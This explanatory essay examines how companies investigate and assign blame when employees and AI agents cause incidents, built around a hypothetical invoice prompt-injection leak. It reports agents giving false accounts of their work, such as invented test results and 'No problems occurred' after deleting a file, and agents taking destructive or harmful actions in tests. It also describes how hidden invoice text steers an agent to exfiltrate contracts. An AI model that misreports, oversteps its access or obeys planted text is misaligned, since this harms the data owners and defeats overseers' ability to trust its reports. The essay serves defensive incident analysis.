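Blaming users also rarely makes them safer, but the poor results of phishing training do not carry over to models. In Anthropic's simulated version of the cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Several things had changed between the models, and the rates don't predict ordinary use because the test software was designed to provoke bad behaviour. Developers still have good reason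 to examine a model's conduct closely and try to correct it.

A deployer usually can't retrain the model, and even the newer models failed in nearly a third of those runs. Complaining that the agent should have known better helps the company in the invoice case about as little as complaining that the clerk should have. The company needs a system that stays secure when agents make the mistakes they are known to make.

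Fear of blame can also make employees hide what happened, but a company can encourage them to be candid by promising not to punish honest mistakes. No comparable promise is known to make an agent's account reliable. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers, though this doesn't show that the model feared anything. Investigators should therefore check an agent's account against logs the agent could not alter.

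The company can therefore tell the developer that its model followed instructions in a stranger's text, without implying that the clerk should have caught it. It can still ask the administrator why an agent checking invoices could open the contracts.

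## How to investigate an incident that involves an employee and an agent

Investigators of plane crashes, hospital deaths and software outages have long had to explain mistakes by competent people. Their methods separate explaining how a loss happened from judging the people involved. A company that begins by judging people tends to stop investigating once it has found someone to blame.

### How safety investigators explain a mistake

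The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each layer, such as a machine, a rule or a person who checks, has holes, and a loss happens when the holes line up. In *Human Error: Models and Management* (2000), he distinguished active failures, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers and managers leave in it. In the invoice case, the clerk's approval was the active failure. The broad role and the vague prompt were latent conditions that the company could have found before any attacker did.

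Airlines use a checklist based on the same idea, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how investigators use it to look for causes at four levels: the organisation, its supervision, the conditions before the unsafe act, and the act itself. For the leak, these might be the company's habit of giving agents broad roles, the lack of any limit on prompts per person, the sixty prompts before the one that led to the leak, and the click.

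One layer's failure can cause another's, although Reason's picture can make the layers look independent. If the harness took the words "send reconciliation report" from the agent's description of its action, the attacker's text also shaped the request the clerk saw, which would have weakened the human check.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method that deals better with such connections. It is called CAST, for Causal Analysis based on System Theory, and her *CAST Handbook* (2019) treats safety as a problem of control. A controller is any person or software whose job includes keeping a danger in check. To do that job, a controller needs a way to act, feedback about what is happening and a reasonably accurate picture of the system. The investigator works through five tasks:

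1. Establish what happened, and what danger the system should have contained.
2. Map the controllers and the information that passes between them.
3. For each controller, find out what it did and why that seemed right at the time.
4. Look for problems that affected several controllers, such as poor communication or pressure to save time.
5. Recommend changes, and check later whether they worked.

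For the third task, an investigator would ask what the clerk thought the agent was about to send, and what on the screen could have corrected that belief. These questions are more useful than "Why did you approve it?"

Agents that work without people often fail to correct errors. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues read the full records of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An investigator who asked only where the error began would have missed the failure to correct it in most of the 95 runs.

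### How they judge the people involved

Software companies often hold a blameless review after an outage. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes a written review that assumes everyone involved had good intentions and acted sensibly on the information they had. This encourages people to say what they really did. The assumption is a rule for running the review, and the evidence may later show that it was wrong about someone.

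In a just culture, the organisation doesn't punish ordinary error but keeps sanctions for reckless or malicious conduct. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who wrote *Just Culture* (2007), doubts that the facts alone determine where the line between the two falls. Somebody has to decide, so he thinks it matters a great deal who has that power and whether they understand the work.

The substitution test helps an investigator judge whether to blame the individual. James Reason adopted it from Neil Johnston, an aviation safety specialist, in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). The investigator imagines replacing the person with someone of similar training and experience who knows only what that person knew. If the substitute would probably have done the same, blaming the person explains little, and replacing them would not prevent the next accident.

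In Reason's scheme, the investigator first asks whether the person intended harm or knowingly broke a rule that was clear and workable. The investigator then applies the substitution test, asking whether a comparable colleague might have done the same thing. A whole department may share a bad habit, so passing the test clears the individual more readily than the department.

### What caused 290 reported failures

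Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files. They looked for causes in the model, the harness and the user's review of the agent's actions. A report could have causes of more than one kind:

| Kind of cause | Reports | What the kind includes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 (58%) | Wrong actions (130), ignored or forgotten instructions (56), prompt injection (21) |
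| Harness | 218 (75%) | Safeguards that failed (147), policies that were too rigid (130) |
| User review | 105 (36%) | Automatic approval (80), uninformative prompts (31) |

The three counts add up to 491, so each report has about 1.7 kinds of cause on average. In one case, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its protection against deletion so the agent could clear duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The rigid safeguard, the user's decision to turn it off and the agent's deletions all contributed to the loss.

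The "user review" category includes 31 reports in which the prompt did not tell the user what the command would do. Vendors design these prompts, so an analyst could reasonably have counted those reports under the harness alone. The analysis also has no category for an administrator or employer, since most of the reports concern coding agents running on a user's own machine. It would probably have counted the broad role in the invoice case as a harness policy, without showing who chose that role.

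The researchers analysed 100 reports by hand to define the categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers compared its labels with theirs for the first 100. They reviewed the rest manually and refined the definitions as they went. The labels are therefore based on an informed reading of public reports rather than on rerunning the failures. The researchers also built a file system that addresses the weaknesses they found, which gave them an interest in dividing up the causes this way.

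Public reports are a skewed sample in several ways:

- **Where they came from.** GitHub issues, which are public messages to a program's developers, supplied 205 of the 290. People write them to complain about a product, and someone who caused a loss by careless clicking has less reason to post.
- **What the researchers left out.** They excluded cases in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action, which lowers the count for users.
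- **What counted as a report.** Only 158 described confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated effect, which probably raises the count for harnesses.
- **What nobody noticed.** A deleted folder is obvious, but a stolen password may not be. In the cases where the victim never noticed the harm, security researchers had made the report.

Prompt injection appeared in only 7% of the reports, but that figure is a poor guide to the risk in a purchasing department, where the agent reads documents from strangers all day and an employee may see nothing to report after a successful theft. The study gives investigators better reason to expect several causes than to assume any one cause is rare.

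### The records a review needs

Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an agent incident into three groups. System factors include the model's training and the harness. Contextual factors include the task, the available tools and any hostile text. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, though the researchers use the term without assuming that an agent has a mind. An investigator needs the right records to test explanations from each group.

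Ezell and colleagues illustrate the problem with EchoLeak, a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. The right repair depends on whether the model mistook the instructions for a user's request or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway, and Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information which had happened.

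Their recommended records include activity logs, documentation of the system, and details of each tool the agent used. For an incident with an employee in it, the essential items are these:

| Record | What it would settle in the invoice case |
|---|---|
| The user's instructions, word for word | Whether the clerk asked for contracts or for an outside message |
| Every tool call, with its time and result | When the agent opened the contracts, and which ones left |
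| The origin of each piece of content the model read | Which invoice held the hidden text |
| The permissions in force, and who set them | Why the agent could open the contracts |
| The prompt as displayed, beside the action the harness carried out | What the clerk agreed to |
| The versions of the model, harness and standing instructions | Whether a recent update mattered, and how to rebuild the run |

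The wording of the prompt shown to the employee is easy to lose. If the log recorded only "user approved: yes", investigators could not tell the clerk's vague prompt from a clear warning.

A list of events also doesn't show how they were connected. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, contrasts ordinary logs with execution graphs, which link each action to the content and earlier steps it depended on. In the invoice case, a log might show only that the agent read forty invoices and then searched the drive, while a graph would link the search for contracts to one supplier's invoice.

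Missing inputs make a failure harder to trace. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an AI investigator the records of 220 failed runs. It found the decisive step in 30% of cases with complete records, and in 17% without the agents' inputs and the description of the system.

An AI provider may delete its records before anyone knows of a breach. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some customers had agreements under which the provider kept nothing. If the suppliers in the invoice case discovered the leak after six weeks, the company would need its own copy of the records. The complete log would contain some of the stolen contracts, so the company should restrict access to it and remove sensitive passages from any version it shares.

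### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

An agent's model, if asked after an incident what happened, has no memory of the run beyond the text the harness supplies, so its answer is new text written about the record. The reasoning it wrote during the run is more useful, although Ezell and colleagues warn that this reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced the action.

Agents' statements about damage they have caused are also unreliable. In 68% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could identify the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it acknowledged the harm and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results. One agent reported "No problems occurred" just after deleting a file.

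An agent's apology also proves little. Lasser-Chere and colleagues argue that an agent's behaviour isn't reliable evidence of the inner states it would suggest in a person. A clerk who apologises may be admitting that they knew better, whereas an agent's apology may only be a likely continuation of a conversation in which someone has complained.

Investigators can instead trace each action back to what prompted it. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) sorts actions into those the user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those the agent initiated, and those nobody can classify. The theft of the contracts needs another category because a third party instructed it. Classifying it as "initiated by the agent" would leave the attacker out of the record.

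Tracing still relies on reading a finished record. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that investigators can't tell from such a record whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. They want investigators to test the suspected cause by rerunning the agent from a saved moment. In the invoice case, investigators would run the agent from just before it read the attacker's invoice, with and without the hidden text.

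A saved state has to include everything that can affect the run, and it is easy to leave something out. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position of the random number generator, and once it was included, every copy matched the original. Investigators should therefore compare a restored run with the original run, not only with other restored runs. With a commercial model they may be unable to reproduce a run exactly, so they need to repeat each version many times and compare how often each outcome occurs.

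### Software that looks for the faulty step

Reading long records is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, created Who&When, a set of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. They spent 84 hours and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their initial labels. The best automated scores were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

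Results have improved since. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked recent models to find the mistake. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) selected the steps that had contributed to the final result, then gave those to a model. They also tried their method on LongRCA, a collection of 1,140 much longer runs that Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) introduced in *LongRCA Bench*.

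| Method and test | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Best scores in 2025, Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 asked directly, Who&When | 67–82% | 36–51% |
| CoLFA, Who&When | 65–70% | 45–47% |
| CoLFA, LongRCA | 52% | 22–24% |

The ranges for Claude Opus 5 cover the two parts of Who&When, while those for CoLFA cover different underlying models. The percentages for Claude Opus 5 are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 runs, so its exact ranking against CoLFA is unreliable. On long runs, which are closer to a month of invoices, the best methods miss the decisive step about three times in four.

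Some published scores are far higher. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 91% on Who&When Pro, a larger collection in which researchers planted the errors. But *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports finding 91% of the faulty steps in that collection and only 27% of those in a set of natural failures.

Planting an error can leave traces that make it easy to detect. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that in two of the systems in Who&When Pro, a simple classifier could identify 95% to 100% of the faulty steps from each step alone. In one system, the planting procedure had left no written reasoning after the error. Models trained on those runs scored almost perfectly, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers filled in the missing reasoning.

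Even a perfect tool would depend on how someone defines the decisive step. Under the Who&When definition, the decisive step in the invoice leak would probably be step 5, where the agent followed the hidden text. Chen and colleagues instead attribute a failure to a later checker if it had the explicit job of catching the mistake and missed it. Their checkers are software, but a company that applied the rule to its staff would attribute the same leak to the clerk.

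These tools also search only the agent's steps, so they miss the administrator's choice of role. They can suggest where an investigator should start reading. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) accepts automated labels for sorting minor failures, but requires a named person to make any decision that assigns responsibility within an organisation.

### The invoice case from timeline to findings

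The company first stops the agent, preserves the logs and checks whether other messages went to the same address. The investigator then interviews the clerk, before anyone has settled on an explanation, and builds a timeline from the records. To guard against hindsight bias, each entry includes what the people involved could have known then.

Suppose the records and interviews establish the following:

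| Controller | What it had to go on | Why it did not stop the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator | A request to connect the agent, and a ready-made role that could read the whole drive | A narrow role would have taken an afternoon, and nobody had said that the agent would read outsiders' documents |
| Model | The clerk's request and the attacker's text, in one sequence | It followed the attacker's text |
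| Harness | The clerk's instruction, the outside address and the list of attachments | The vendor had not designed it to display or compare them |
| Clerk | The words "send reconciliation report", after sixty harmless prompts | The request matched the task |
| Manager | Weekly figures for use of the agent | The figures did not include the number of prompts each person answered |

The harness had all the facts the clerk needed but did not display any of them. A timeline alone would not have made this obvious, because it lists events, and the harness's failure to show the address would not appear as one.

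The investigator next tests the explanation. Suppose the agent collects contracts in 14 of 20 reruns with the hidden text and in none of 20 without it. That is strong evidence that the text caused the theft, and it shows that a similar invoice would probably work again. In another set of reruns, the agent has narrower permissions. It still tries to open the contracts in most of them, but the permissions block it every time.

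Once the investigator knows what the clerk saw, they can apply the substitution test. Of Anthropic's professional testers, 86.4% approved an openly dangerous command, and the rate rose to about 95% after 50 or more prompts. The clerk's request looked far more ordinary, and because the prompt named no recipient, the clerk's knowledge of the suppliers could not help. A comparable clerk would very probably have approved it too, so the clerk passes the test.

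The company can check this by placing a harmless version of the same prompt among the ordinary requests of ten other clerks who haven't heard how the leak happened. If all ten approved it, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 26%, but it would be hard to call this clerk unusually careless.

The investigator should assess the administrator in the same way, for example by giving several other administrators the original request and asking them to set up the agent. If they all choose the broad role, the main problem is the options the system gives them. If most build a narrow one, the investigator needs to find out whether this administrator lacked training, lacked time or didn't care.

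The findings might then read:

1. Hidden text in a supplier's invoice led the agent to collect and send confidential contracts.
2. The agent's role gave it access to contracts that its task did not require. The head of IT will replace the role and review those of the company's other agents.
3. The approval prompt omitted the recipient and the attachments. The company will block outside messages from the agent until the vendor corrects this.
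4. The clerk approved the message. A comparable clerk would probably have done the same, and the review found no fault.
5. The review could not establish whether the manager's usage target contributed. The clerk had used the agent before the target existed, but less often.

None of these findings contains the phrase "human error". The fourth still includes what the clerk did, because leaving it out would make the account false. The fifth is marked as uncertain, which is better than blaming the target or leaving the uncertainty out of the report.

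### Whether blameless review lets careless people off

Critics worry that blameless review makes people less careful, and they also object that it is unfair. Some people are careless, and colleagues who follow the rules may resent seeing them excused. The fairness objection is partly valid when a company assumes that no one was to blame and never checks.

Such cases seem to be a minority. Reason reported that reviewers in aviation maintenance had judged about 90% of quality lapses to be blameless. The figure is for trained staff in a heavily regulated industry and may not hold for office workers with a new tool, but it suggests that a review that begins by looking for a culprit will usually be misdirected.

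Suppose the administrator picked the ready-made role because the setup page recommended it, and didn't know that the agent would read documents from strangers. A just culture treats this as an ordinary mistake. The company should change the setup page and explain the danger, and punishing the administrator would add nothing.

The second administrator receives a written warning that the agent reads outside invoices and can open every contract. A safe role is available and would take ten minutes to apply. The administrator understands the warning and has the time, but leaves the broad role in place because changing it is dull work. That is reckless, because the administrator knew of a serious risk and ignored it without a good reason. A sanction would be fair even if no attacker had sent an invoice.

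The role and the leak are the same in both versions, but they differ in what the administrator knew and could easily have done. The company can learn this only by investigating before it judges. Dekker's concern about who draws the line also applies. The manager who set the usage target and the executive who bought the agent both benefit if the administrator looks reckless, so the company should give the decision to someone else who understands the administrator's work.

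## How blame and work targets change what employees do

An investigation can begin only when someone in the company knows that something has gone wrong. Suppose the clerk in the invoice case looks through the sent messages an hour after approving the report and sees an address that nobody in the department uses. If the clerk calls the security team at once, the company can stop the agent, warn the suppliers and remove the attacker's invoice before another agent reads it, but the clerk would have to admit approving the message.

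### How punishment delays a report

Suppose the company takes a $1,000 bonus from anyone who causes a leak and $2,000 from anyone who hides one. The clerk thinks there is a 20% chance that the company will trace the leak without help:

Cost of reporting: $1,000

Expected cost of silence: 0.2 × $2,000 = $400

Staying silent is cheaper for the clerk, though it may cost the company far more. Doubling both penalties would not help, because reporting would then cost $2,000 and silence $800. The company could make reporting cheaper by charging less than $400 for a reported mistake, or by raising the chance of discovery above 50%. Better logs would raise that chance, but they may go unread for weeks.

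Many people would report a leak even if doing so hurt them in some way. The prospect of punishment can still delay them, because employees who aren't sure anything is wrong have a reason to wait for proof.

### Evidence from hospitals and air traffic control

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) compared drug errors in eight hospital units. Detected error rates were higher where staff rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly, although Edmondson had expected well-led units to have fewer errors. The best units appeared to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst, according to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*.

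A second researcher, who did not know these results, then observed the units and interviewed their staff. In the two units that reported the most mistakes, nurses thought it normal to document them. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse in a more punitive unit who had made a mistake: "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." Edmondson concluded that a detected error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them.

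The finding is a correlation from only eight units, and the open units might really have made more errors. A study of 28 units in 20 hospitals gives some evidence against this. According to *The association between patient safety culture and adverse events*, it found fewer unintended events where the response to errors was less punitive and where staff were more willing to report. That is also a correlation, and a unit with few serious errors may find it easier to be lenient.

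In 2001, Denmark passed a law that made incident reporting compulsory and confidential for air traffic controllers, and protected those who reported from punishment. Controllers had reported 15 cases of aircraft coming too close together in the year before the law, and reported 40 to 50 in the year after, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international aviation safety network. The number of actual incidents probably did not triple in a year. But because the law changed several things at once, the increase in reports cannot all be attributed to the protection from punishment.

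A company that ranks departments by how few agent incidents they report may reward those that hide the most. The security chief of a US government agency, interviewed for *From Compliance to Impact* (2023), had once seen fewer incidents as success but now wanted "more better-reported incidents".

### Evidence from computer security

Organisations often punish employees for security mistakes. In a survey of professionals who run security awareness programmes, 42% of organisations took disciplinary action, 63% told the employee's line manager and 15% named and shamed the employee, according to SoS-VO's *4 in 10 Organizations Punish Staff For Cybersecurity Errors*.

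Renaud, Searle and Dupuis, in *Shame in Cyber Security*, asked people who had accidentally caused an incident what happened next. Many had felt guilt and shame, and some employers made these feelings worse, which did lasting harm to the employees' wellbeing and working relationships. One person's manager stopped trusting him and checked his work continuously, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Employees who received support later had a much stronger relationship with their employer. These accounts are people's own recollections, and employers may have responded more harshly to worse mistakes.

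Surveys about hiding incidents are weaker evidence. In a 2025 survey by the data-security company Cohesity, 39% of UK office workers said they would not report a suspected attack, according to Daily Security Review's *Employee Fear of Reprisal Leads to Unreported Cyber Attacks*. ITPro reported that 17% did not want people to think it was their fault, 17% worried about getting into trouble and 11% would try to fix the problem themselves. But the respondents were predicting their own behaviour. Infosecurity Magazine's *Half of Employees Fear Punishment for Reporting Security Mistakes* has a misleading title, because the survey it describes questioned 163 security professionals rather than employees in general, according to People Matters.

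CREST, a UK research centre on security threats, says that some of the claimed harms of phishing simulations, including reduced trust and less reporting, had not been directly tested. It still warns employers that fear of punishment can stop people from reporting incidents. The warning is plausible and fits the evidence from hospitals, but it goes beyond what the security experiments have shown.

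Researchers have better evidence about what encourages employees to report suspicious emails. In their 15-month trial, Lain and colleagues told some employees the result of every report they made, and told others only when they had reported a legitimate email by mistake. The first group reported more. In a later trial, promising a box of chocolates made no significant difference. Telling the clerk what the security team did with a report may therefore encourage more reporting than a prize would, and it costs very little.

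### Whether people take less care without consequences

Some experiments support the objection that people who face no consequences take less care. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, researchers randomly assigned employees to different responses to failing a fake phishing test. One group received an email, copied to their manager, warning that another failure would mean compulsory training. Among employees who failed at least one test, the results were as follows:

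| Entered a password in | Warned, with a copy to the manager | No warning or training |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the three tests | 14.0% | 23.6% |
| All three tests | 1.5% | 7.9% |

The sanction was mild, and nobody told the comparison group that they had failed, so being told may be enough to explain the difference. In a field experiment, Kim, Lee and Kim (2020, *Deterrent effects of punishment and training on insider security threats*) also found that punished employees were less likely to fall for phishing again.

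CREST's experiment took performance pay from participants who made mistakes. This made them less susceptible to phishing, but they felt more anxious, more burdened and less fairly treated. A brief training message also reduced susceptibility, without those effects. *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* (2020), a review of earlier research, describes the findings on punishment as mixed and adds that sanctions do not deter people unless the organisation enforces them.

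These studies measured responses to fake emails, and none established whether punished employees became less willing to report real mistakes. An employer needs to know both effects. Suppose a company has 100 mistakes a year. Each costs $10,000 if someone reports it promptly and $50,000 otherwise, and employees report 80 of them:

(80 × $10,000) + (20 × $50,000) = $1.8 million

If punishment reduced the number of mistakes to 70, the company would save money only if employees still reported more than about 61% of them. Below that level, the extra delay would cost more than the extra care saved. No study described here measured how far reporting falls, so an employer can't tell from this evidence whether punishment would save money.

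A company with a just culture can punish recklessness and concealment without discouraging reports, provided it does not punish honest mistakes that employees report promptly. Employees may well accept this. Dupuis, Searle and Renaud (2024), in *Finding Grace in Responses to Adverse Cybersecurity Incidents*, gave 60 people two stories about workplace mistakes. The participants generally favoured leniency for the security mistake but often blamed the employee in the other story. The researchers also found few studies of whether forgiveness works.

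### Targets for using AI

Some employees have to worry about using AI too little as well as using it badly. Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was closely tracking adoption, the Financial Times reported in its story on the Kiro outage, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools, according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026).

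He and colleagues studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025. Engineers were to use AI to double the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that the company accepted per engineer each month. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, but code review changed too:

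| | Before the target | April 2026 or end of study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed automatically by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, from roughly 11% of the total before the target to roughly 32% at the end.

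This did not obviously reduce quality. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, and developers did not make an unusual number of bug fixes after AI-written changes. Automated review may have been good enough for much of the work. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss some defects and incidents, and a security weakness can go unnoticed until somebody exploits it.

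The target may not have caused the change in review. Output barely changed when the officer announced the target. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they began using AI, and rose further as they used it more. The figures for review also come from a single company with no comparison group. They show that review can decline while a company meets its target, and because the target counted only accepted changes, managers could not see the decline from it. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much people review, and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output.

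Amazon's retail business responded to its outages in March 2026 by requiring junior and mid-level engineers to have a more senior engineer approve their AI-assisted changes, according to *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Such a rule helps only if the senior engineers have time for the extra reviews.

### When the clerk cannot meet both demands

The manager in the invoice case wants the team to use the agent more, and the company's handbook tells employees to check every action before approving it. Suppose the clerk's other duties take five hours of an eight-hour day, leaving three for the agent's requests. A clear prompt takes 33 seconds to judge, as in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. A vague prompt takes perhaps four minutes, because the clerk has to open the files to find out what the agent is about to send.

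| | 61 prompts a day | 122 prompts a day |
|---|---|---|
| Clear prompts, 33 seconds each | 34 minutes | 1 hour 7 minutes |
| Vague prompts, 4 minutes each | 4 hours 4 minutes | 8 hours 8 minutes |

The clerk could check everything if the prompts were clear, even if the manager doubled the target. But with vague prompts, even a conscientious clerk already needs an hour more than the day allows, and doubling the target would take up more than the whole working day.

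The clerk then has to neglect one of the two instructions. The manager receives weekly figures for use of the agent but none for checks, and so would notice a missed target at once but a missed check only after a leak. Most people in the clerk's position would skip checks. If an investigator later cites the handbook, the company will be blaming the clerk for breaking a rule that the clerk could not follow while meeting the company's target.

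The clerk could have told the manager that there wasn't enough time, and that would have been right. An employee who says nothing for months bears some responsibility for the silence. But this too is a report of a problem, and making it is risky in a company that dismisses people for not using AI. The manager can multiply the number of prompts by the time each one takes before setting the target, and so avoid relying on the clerk to speak up.

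### Agents the company has not approved

Employees under pressure may also use tools the company doesn't know about. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in June that two thirds of office workers admitted secretly using AI tools their employers had banned. In October, *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reported that half of workers used unapproved tools every month. The two articles are linked to the technology companies PagerDuty and Ricoh, which have products to sell. The figures also cover AI tools in general, so they may mostly reflect people asking a chatbot for help rather than using agents with access to company files.

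Official evidence is thinner. The National Cybersecurity Alliance surveyed 1,000 small-business leaders for its *2026 Small Business Cybersecurity Awareness & Practices Survey*, produced with the US government's cybersecurity agency, and concluded that AI adoption had outpaced governance. However, leaders cannot easily count AI use that their staff hide from them.

A strict ban can make this worse for the same reason that punishment delays reports. Suppose the clerk had broken a clear rule by using a personal agent to reconcile the invoices. The clerk would deserve more blame than in the original case, because they deliberately chose a tool the company could not supervise. But the company would have no log and no control over the agent's permissions. It would also be less likely to hear about the leak, because reporting it would mean admitting to using the banned tool. Slava Borilin of the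 security company Kaspersky made a similar point about older technology in Security Magazine, arguing that strict but unclear policies leave frightened employees trying only to avoid punishment.

None of these surveys compares companies with strict bans to similar companies without them, so they cannot show that bans increase hidden use. A ban probably stops some people, and a company that handles medical records may have good reason to impose one. It will work better if the company also blocks the tool technically and offers an approved one that does the job, which employees can use openly. Tangermann reports in *Amazon Admits Its Flagship AI Coding Tool Isn’t Good Enough* that Amazon told its staff in November 2025 that it did not plan to support more outside coding tools, but later gave way to employees who wanted OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude.

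Rules are also less effective if senior people ignore them. Top executives were nearly twice as likely as frontline staff to favour speed over AI security controls, according to Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026). In the phishing experiment by Kim and colleagues, people in higher positions were also more likely to fall for the fake emails, so a company that disciplines only junior staff would miss some of its riskiest users.

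### When the security chief may be blamed

The people who receive reports also have incentives. In November 2016, hackers told Joe Sullivan, then Uber's chief security officer, that they had stolen company data. The stolen data included records of about 57 million riders and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report weaknesses, and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. At the time, the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating Uber's security because of an earlier breach, and Sullivan did not tell it about the new one.

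Uber's new management disclosed the breach a year later and dismissed him. In October 2022, a jury convicted him of obstructing the commission's investigation and of concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025. Travis Kalanick, who was chief executive at the time of the payment and knew about it, never faced charges.

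The jury convicted Sullivan for hiding the breach, not for failing to prevent it, so the lesson for security chiefs should be to disclose incidents promptly. But a chief who fears being blamed for any breach may instead avoid putting known risks in writing. A memo warning that the company's agents have overly broad roles, for example, could later be used as evidence that the chief knew. No study described here measures how often chiefs avoid documenting risks for this reason.

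The company can reduce the temptation by deciding who may accept such a risk. If the security chief warns in writing that the purchasing agent can read every contract, and the head of purchasing chooses to keep it running, the warning protects the chief and shows who made the decision. If the chief must answer for every leak but cannot restrict the agent, the chief is in much the same position as the clerk.

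## How liability is divided among employers, vendors and victims

The attacker ought to pay for the leak in the invoice case, but the company will probably never identify them. The suppliers whose contracts leaked then bear the loss, unless the law or a contract shifts it to the company, the vendor or the developer. A company can owe compensation even if nobody who works there deserves blame, so lawyers and economists have looked for reasons other than blame to make one party pay instead of another.

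### Making the cheapest preventer pay

In *The Cost of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should mainly try to reduce the total cost of accidents, including the cost of preventing them. He also counted the cost of spreading losses and of running the legal system. One way to reduce the total is to charge the loss to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, which gives that party a reason to take the precaution. According to Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, he wanted this rule to replace arguments about fault.

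Suppose a purchasing department expects to lose $10,000 a year to manipulated agents, for example from a 1% chance of a $1 million leak. Its clerk answers 5,000 prompts a year. Reading each one carefully would take about 80 seconds, which would cost $3,300 a year at $30 an hour. Because the prompts are vague, this would reduce the expected loss by only $1,000. The administrator could narrow the agent's role for $800 and reduce the expected loss by $8,000.

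| Precaution | Yearly cost | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Careful reading | $3,300 | $9,000 | $12,300 |
| Narrower role | $800 | $2,000 | $2,800 |
| Both | $4,100 | $1,000 | $5,100 |

The last row generously assumes that careful reading would still prevent $1,000 of loss after the administrator had narrowed the role. Even so, narrowing the role alone costs the least.

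If the clerk had to pay for leaks, nothing would improve, because the clerk can't change the role and careful reading costs more than it saves. The suppliers can do even less, since they may not know that the company uses an agent. If the company had to pay, it would probably narrow the role, which would save it $7,200 a year.

The vendor may also have a cheap precaution. Suppose it could spend $50,000, or $50 for each of 1,000 similar customers, to make every prompt show the recipient and the attachments. If this removed another $500 from each customer's expected loss, the total in the example would fall from $2,800 to $2,350. The company could then most cheaply prevent losses caused by a broad role, and the vendor could most cheaply prevent those caused by an uninformative prompt.

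This argument depends on the parties knowing which of them can prevent the loss at the lowest cost. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, consider accidents that either of two parties could avoid when neither knows what care would cost the other. Each takes too little care because neither can predict whom a court will hold liable, and care by either one reduces the chance of liability for both. Suppose the company and the vendor could each prevent a $10,000 loss for $6,000, and each expects a 50% chance of having to pay for the loss. One of them should take the precaution, but neither does, because the $6,000 cost exceeds the $5,000 each expects to pay on average.

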